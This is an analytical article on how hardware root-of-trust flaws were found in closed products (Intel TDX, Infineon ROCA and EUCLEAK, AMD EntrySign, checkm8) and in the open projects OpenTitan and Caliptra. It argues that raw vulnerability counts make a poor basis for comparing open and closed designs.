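An attacker who can guess a secret one byte at a time needs at most 256 × *n* guesses to recover *n* bytes, instead of up to 256ⁿ. Cohen and colleagues read a virtual machine's private memory this way and also extracted part of the processor's own identity keys. Missing checks and uncleared secrets are also common among the bugs in Caliptra's firmware.

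Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect virtual machines from the cloud company that runs them. TDX does more than a narrowly defined root of trust, but its firmware similarly protects secrets and helps produce attestations. Google Project Zero (2023) reported 10 vulnerabilities in version 1.0 and five areas that needed extra protection. Intel fixed all 10 vulnerabilities before the final release. Only two of the vulnerabilities were memory-safety errors, according to SecurityWeek, and logic errors were the most common kind.

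Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code, mainly to let a protected virtual machine move between servers while running. Microsoft reviewed it with Intel first. Intel's report on the review lists 29 possible attacks they examined, six confirmed vulnerabilities and 15 recommendations. Three of the vulnerabilities broke the basic guarantee that customers' data would be protected.

Google then spent five months of 2025 on the same version. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report five more vulnerabilities, all present in the production release. Four leaked the TDX firmware's confidential memory. The fifth let a malicious host take over a virtual machine completely. According to CRN, a trade magazine, the host could change the virtual machine's setting from "migratable" to "debug" while moving it and then read its decrypted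 contents, even after the customer had checked its attestation. Intel has since released fixed versions, and Google found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws against its customers.

These reviews go deeper than most outsiders could. Google's team had Intel's guidance, the source code and a server for testing attacks. It also used its Gemini model to help analyse the code, while two conventional analysis tools found little. But the vendor still decides what reviewers can see. Swidowski and colleagues could not review the source of MCHECK, which checks the processor's configuration before TDX starts. A small company that buys a few servers also has little chance of negotiating a review like Google's.

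TDX also gives reason not to expect too much from publishing source code. Intel (2026) states that the TDX firmware's source is public, so outsiders could probably have read the faulty code before Google reported the problems. Two large companies reviewed it in turn, with Intel's help, and seem to have found more problems than the public did.

### Two flaws in certified Infineon chips

Infineon is one of the largest makers of secure elements, which go into passports, bank cards and security tokens. Independent laboratories with access to the source examine these chips for Common Criteria certification. Outsiders nevertheless found two serious flaws that the laboratories had missed.

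In January 2017, researchers from Masaryk University, the company Enigma Bridge and Ca' Foscari University found the flaw now known as ROCA. According to CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, they noticed unusual patterns in large numbers of keys they had exported from smartcards. They did not reverse-engineer the chip or its software.

An RSA key is secure because nobody can work out which two large primes its owner multiplied to make it. Infineon's software saved time by choosing only primes of the form

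*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of many small primes. This left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. It also marked the public keys. If you divide an affected key by 11, for example, the remainder is always 1 or 10, while an ordinary key can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. Similar tests with other small primes identify an affected key almost with certainty.

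An attacker needed only the public key to carry out the attack, and breaking a common 2048-bit key would have cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be 100 to 1,000 times higher. The flaw had been in certified products since at least 2012. Some owners could install an update, but others had to replace the device, switch to a different type of key or generate their keys elsewhere.

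The cryptography blog cr.yp.to (2017) argues that Infineon's method apparently never had a public review, and that certification had encouraged the lack of review. The certification scheme gives a product credit for making an attacker's job harder, and keeping the design secret does that. A cryptographer who saw the formula would have had good reason to be suspicious, so ROCA is strong evidence for publishing at least the cryptographic code.

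EUCLEAK, the flaw whose fix Roche declined to test, had existed for about 14 years when he published it in September 2024. It affects ECDSA, a common signature scheme. To sign a message with hash *h*, a chip picks a one-time secret *k*, derives a public number *r* from it and calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹ · (*h* + *r* · *x*) mod *N*

where *x* is the private key and *N* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula and calculate *x*. Infineon's chips multiplied *k* by a random mask before calculating its inverse, but the calculation took a varying amount of time that depended on the masked value. Roche recovered that value from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The mask was short enough for him to try every possibility.

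Roche worked out the method on a programmable smartcard with a similar chip, then used it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a security token for logging in to websites. The attack needs a few minutes with the opened device and about a day of computing. Nobody can update the firmware on a YubiKey, so tokens already sold keep the flaw. NinjaLab, his company, notes that newer YubiKeys use Yubico's own cryptographic software instead of Infineon's.

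About 80 certification evaluations had missed the problem. Many were renewals for the same families of chips, so they were not 80 independent searches, but they still show that access to the source and a demanding standard do not guarantee that a laboratory will find a flaw. Publishing the source might not have exposed this flaw quickly either. LibreSSL, an open cryptographic library, used the same general method for calculating inverses, and Roche quotes an earlier paper that described the method as safe.

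### Flaws that outsiders found without the source

EntrySign was a weakness in how AMD processors check microcode, the small updates that correct a processor's behaviour. The processor stores a short fingerprint of AMD's public key and compares it with the fingerprint of the key in each update. According to Bryant (2026), in *Breaking the Root of Trust*, AMD calculated the fingerprint with AES-CMAC, an authentication code that is safe only while its key stays secret. Several generations of processors used the example key from a US government publication. Roughly speaking, AES-CMAC processes data one block *m*ᵢ at a time:

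*y*ᵢ = *E*(*y*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *m*ᵢ)

where *E* is encryption with the secret key. Someone who knows that key can run the encryption backwards and choose one block so that the final result matches any fingerprint. Google researchers used this to create new public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's, which let them sign their own microcode. They disclosed the flaw in March 2025, about eight years after AMD introduced the first affected processors. A reader of the source could have found the key with a web search. An open project might also have avoided the design altogether, because it would have had no way to keep a shared key secret in public code.

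Google's Titan M, the security chip in several generations of Pixel phones, was closed too. Quarkslab, a French security company, reverse-engineered the firmware and ran a fuzzer on it in an emulator. In 2022 it reported a flaw that let an attacker write one byte outside the intended memory. Its researchers used the flaw to extract keys that the chip was supposed to protect, and Google fixed the firmware that June.

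In April 2018, Kate Temkin and the group fail0verflow separately published attacks on the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. The ROM's USB recovery mode copied as much data as the connected computer requested, without checking that it fitted. Nvidia could correct new units at the factory by writing patches into fuses, but it could not do this for consoles already sold.

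In September 2019, the hacker axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of iPhones from the 4S to the X. MacDonald and colleagues cite this flaw as evidence that such mistakes stay in every device sold. The hacker said he found it by studying a fix Apple made to related start-up code in a test version of iOS 12. Although Apple's source was secret, he could tell from the fix where to look, much as he might have from a public commit.

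### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases from closed roots of trust first, then some of the most important findings in OpenTitan and Caliptra. Each date is the disclosure date, where there was one.

| Flaw | Finder | Access to source | Age when found | Repair in shipped chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Secure Processor, 19 issues (2022) | Google, with AMD | Yes, under agreement | Not stated; already in production | Firmware update |
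| Intel TDX 1.0, 10 vulnerabilities (2023) | Google, with Intel | Yes, under agreement | Found before release | Fixed before release |
| Intel TDX 1.5, 5 vulnerabilities (2026) | Google, with Intel | Yes, except MCHECK | Not stated; already in production | Firmware update |
| Infineon, ROCA (2017) | Academics and Enigma Bridge | No | At least 5 years | Update for some devices |
| Infineon, EUCLEAK (2024) | Roche | No | About 14 years | None for YubiKeys |
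| AMD, EntrySign (2025) | Google researchers | No | About 8 years | Firmware update |
| Google Titan M (2022) | Quarkslab | No | Under 4 years | Firmware update |
| Apple boot ROM, checkm8 (2019) | axi0mX | No | About 8 years | None |
| Nvidia Tegra X1 boot ROM (2018) | Temkin; fail0verflow | No | About 3 years in this chip | None |
| OpenTitan AES, missing fault protection (2022) | Google, lowRISC and Graz | Public | Found before tape-out | Fixed before tape-out |
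| OpenTitan mask generator (2023) | Outside academics | Public | Found before production tape-out | Fixed before production tape-out |
| Caliptra 0.9, signature bypass in ROM (2023) | NCC Group, hired by Microsoft | Public | Found before version 1.0 | Fixed before version 1.0 |
| Caliptra, MCU update bypass (2026) | NVIDIA | Public | In three runtime releases | Firmware update |
| OpenTitan top-level RTL, 5 embargoed bugs (2026) | Mjolnir's developers | Public | Not stated | Workaround or new chip, if affected |

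The open projects' flaws became known earlier, often while the developers could still change the hardware. This is real evidence in their favour, but the projects' youth makes the difference look larger than it is. OpenTitan began in 2018, so nobody could have found a 14-year-old flaw in it. The closed cases are also famous partly because the flaws were old or impossible to repair. A closed vendor's engineers may have caught hundreds of other flaws before tape-out without disclosing them.

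Google's review of TDX 1.0 shows that early access can matter as much as publication. Outsiders who had to wait for a finished product and work without the source code needed years.

### Why raw counts mislead

Chip companies already use vulnerability counts in their marketing. In its 2026 security report, Intel states that AMD reported seven times as many vulnerabilities in its root-of-trust firmware as Intel did between 2023 and 2025. Intel took these figures from both companies' public reports, so a company that discloses more looks worse. Even the two Google reviews would affect such a count differently, because AMD published bulletins for the 19 issues in its shipping product, while Intel fixed its 10 before it had a final product to issue bulletins for.

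Figures for who found the flaws are also hard to compare. Intel credits its own "proactive product security assurance" with finding 96% of the 374 vulnerabilities it addressed in 2024. It also paid bug bounties for 53% of them, so at least 49% must be in both groups. Intel evidently counts bounty reports, which presumably came from outsiders, as part of its own assurance work. Windows Central's *Intel's bold security claims* contrasts the 96% with the 58% of vulnerabilities that AMD found internally. Unless AMD's figure also includes bounty reports, the two numbers measure different things.

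Bryant reports that Intel's own researchers found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities the company mitigated in 2024. This may show that Intel's team is excellent, that bounty hunters rarely find hardware flaws when they cannot read the RTL, or both.

Changing the definition of a flaw can reverse a comparison. Caliptra's core firmware and the code that Intel added for TDX 1.5 are about the same size. In the table below, the narrow count covers CVEs for Caliptra and confirmed vulnerabilities for TDX. The broad count covers all 34 known security bugs for Caliptra. For TDX, it covers the confirmed vulnerabilities plus the 35 less critical weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements that CRN reports.

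| | Caliptra core firmware 2.1.0 | Code added for TDX 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 37,000 | 34,862 |
| Narrow count | 5 | 5 |
| Narrow count per 1,000 lines | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Broad count | 34 | 40 |
| Broad count per 1,000 lines | 0.92 | 1.15 |

Caliptra and Intel's code have similar bug counts when the same definition is used for both. Comparing Caliptra's broad count with Intel's narrow one would make the open code look more than six times as buggy, while the reverse comparison would make Intel's code look about eight times as buggy. Even the counts with matching definitions are weak evidence, because Google's review also covered older TDX code, and several teams searched Caliptra over a different period.

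Outsiders cannot see most of the fixes that closed vendors make internally. They know about the 76 vulnerabilities from Intel's hackathons, more than seven times as many as Google found in TDX 1.0, only because of Kodalapura's article. Open projects log bugs long before release, so their trackers contain many mistakes that never reached a customer. Most of these never get a CVE.

Threat models differ too. Cohen and colleagues included some attacks by a malicious host on an older AMD mode designed for a trustworthy host. Another reviewer might reasonably have left these attacks out.

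The number of people looking for flaws also depends on what they can gain. Millions of people owned iPhones and Switches, and many wanted to run their own software on them, so hobbyists had a strong reason to attack the boot ROMs. Hardly anyone has a similar reason to break a security block inside a data-centre processor, apart from its customers, competitors and governments. A low count of reported flaws may therefore mean only that few people have looked for them.

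### What a fair measure would need

A better measure would count serious flaws that survive into finished chips:

rate = serious flaws in shipped ROM or circuits / design-years

Here a design-year is one chip design in customers' hands for one year. The rate leaves out bugs that developers fixed before tape-out, so an open project would not look worse for keeping a public tracker. Dividing by design-years also keeps a vendor from looking better simply because it has sold fewer designs. Everyone would have to use the same definition of "serious" and the same threat model. Flaws in replaceable firmware would need a separate rate, because owners can usually repair them.

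There is far too little data to use this measure yet. OpenTitan's first chip has been in Chromebooks since March 2026, which is about 0.75 design-years, and nobody has publicly confirmed a serious flaw in its circuits or boot ROM. If serious flaws come to light at a steady rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none in that time is *e*^(−0.75*λ*), which falls to 5% when *λ* is about 4. At 95% confidence, the clean record is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about four serious flaws a year. To rule out a rate of one every five years with the same confidence, OpenTitan would need about 15 design-years without any.

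Caliptra could build up design-years faster because several companies are putting it into different chips. But those chips share the same RTL, so one mistake could affect all of them, and the chips would not count as independent evidence.

The number of bugs found in a root of trust depends partly on how hard people look. In a controlled comparison, similar teams would have the same time, tools and access to examine an open and a closed root of trust of similar size. Independent judges would then assess the findings without knowing which design they came from. No such study appears to exist.

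AI agents could make such a comparison easier. Mjolnir can use models that run on a company's own computers, so the vendor of a closed root of trust could use it without sending its source code to anyone. The vendor could then publish its totals beside Caliptra's, although someone outside the company would need to confirm them. MacDonald and colleagues suggest trying the tool on other projects, but the two they name, Oxide's firmware and Microsoft's Project Cerberus, are also open.

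### Who finds the flaws in open projects

Most of the documented bug finders for OpenTitan and Caliptra had some connection to the projects, although "public scrutiny" often refers to strangers reading the code. The last column of the table shows whether each group could have seen the code if the projects had been closed.

| Finders | Examples | Access to a closed version? |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers and close partners | AES fault weaknesses; most of the team behind Mjolnir | Yes |
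| Integrators | NVIDIA's finds in Caliptra | Yes, as project members |
| Paid auditors | NCC Group's review of Caliptra | Yes, under contract |
| Academics and laboratories working with a project | Fraunhofer AISEC's tests; the San Diego laboratory's work on key leaks | Probably, under agreement |
| Outside academics and specialists | OpenTitan's mask generator; power analysis of Adams Bridge | Probably not |
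| Unaffiliated strangers | No clear example | No |

Some people and organizations fit more than one group. Five of the seven people who did the AES work were at Google, one was at lowRISC and one was at Graz University of Technology. NVIDIA, which Caliptra credits in its disclosure of the MCU update bypass, helps govern the project and has a business interest in the chips. A consortium that shared its code only among members could still have included most of the first four groups.

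The findings of outside academics and specialists are the strongest evidence that publishing the RTL helped, because these researchers probably would not have had access to it otherwise. But they are a small group with unusual skills, and most of their findings concern cryptographic hardware. There is much less evidence that outsiders examine bus connections, reset logic or the rules about which caller may use which command.

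The clearest examples of unaffiliated people finding serious root-of-trust flaws come from closed products, though strangers may have reported smaller bugs in the open projects' public trackers. Temkin and axi0mX had no source code, but the devices were cheap and many people wanted the results. Some of the people who broke Raspberry Pi's partly open RP2350 were also individuals, and they had the incentive of a $20,000 prize. Hobbyists can now buy Chromebooks containing OpenTitan's chip and examine both the hardware and the matching source, but neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra appears to have offered them a comparable prize.
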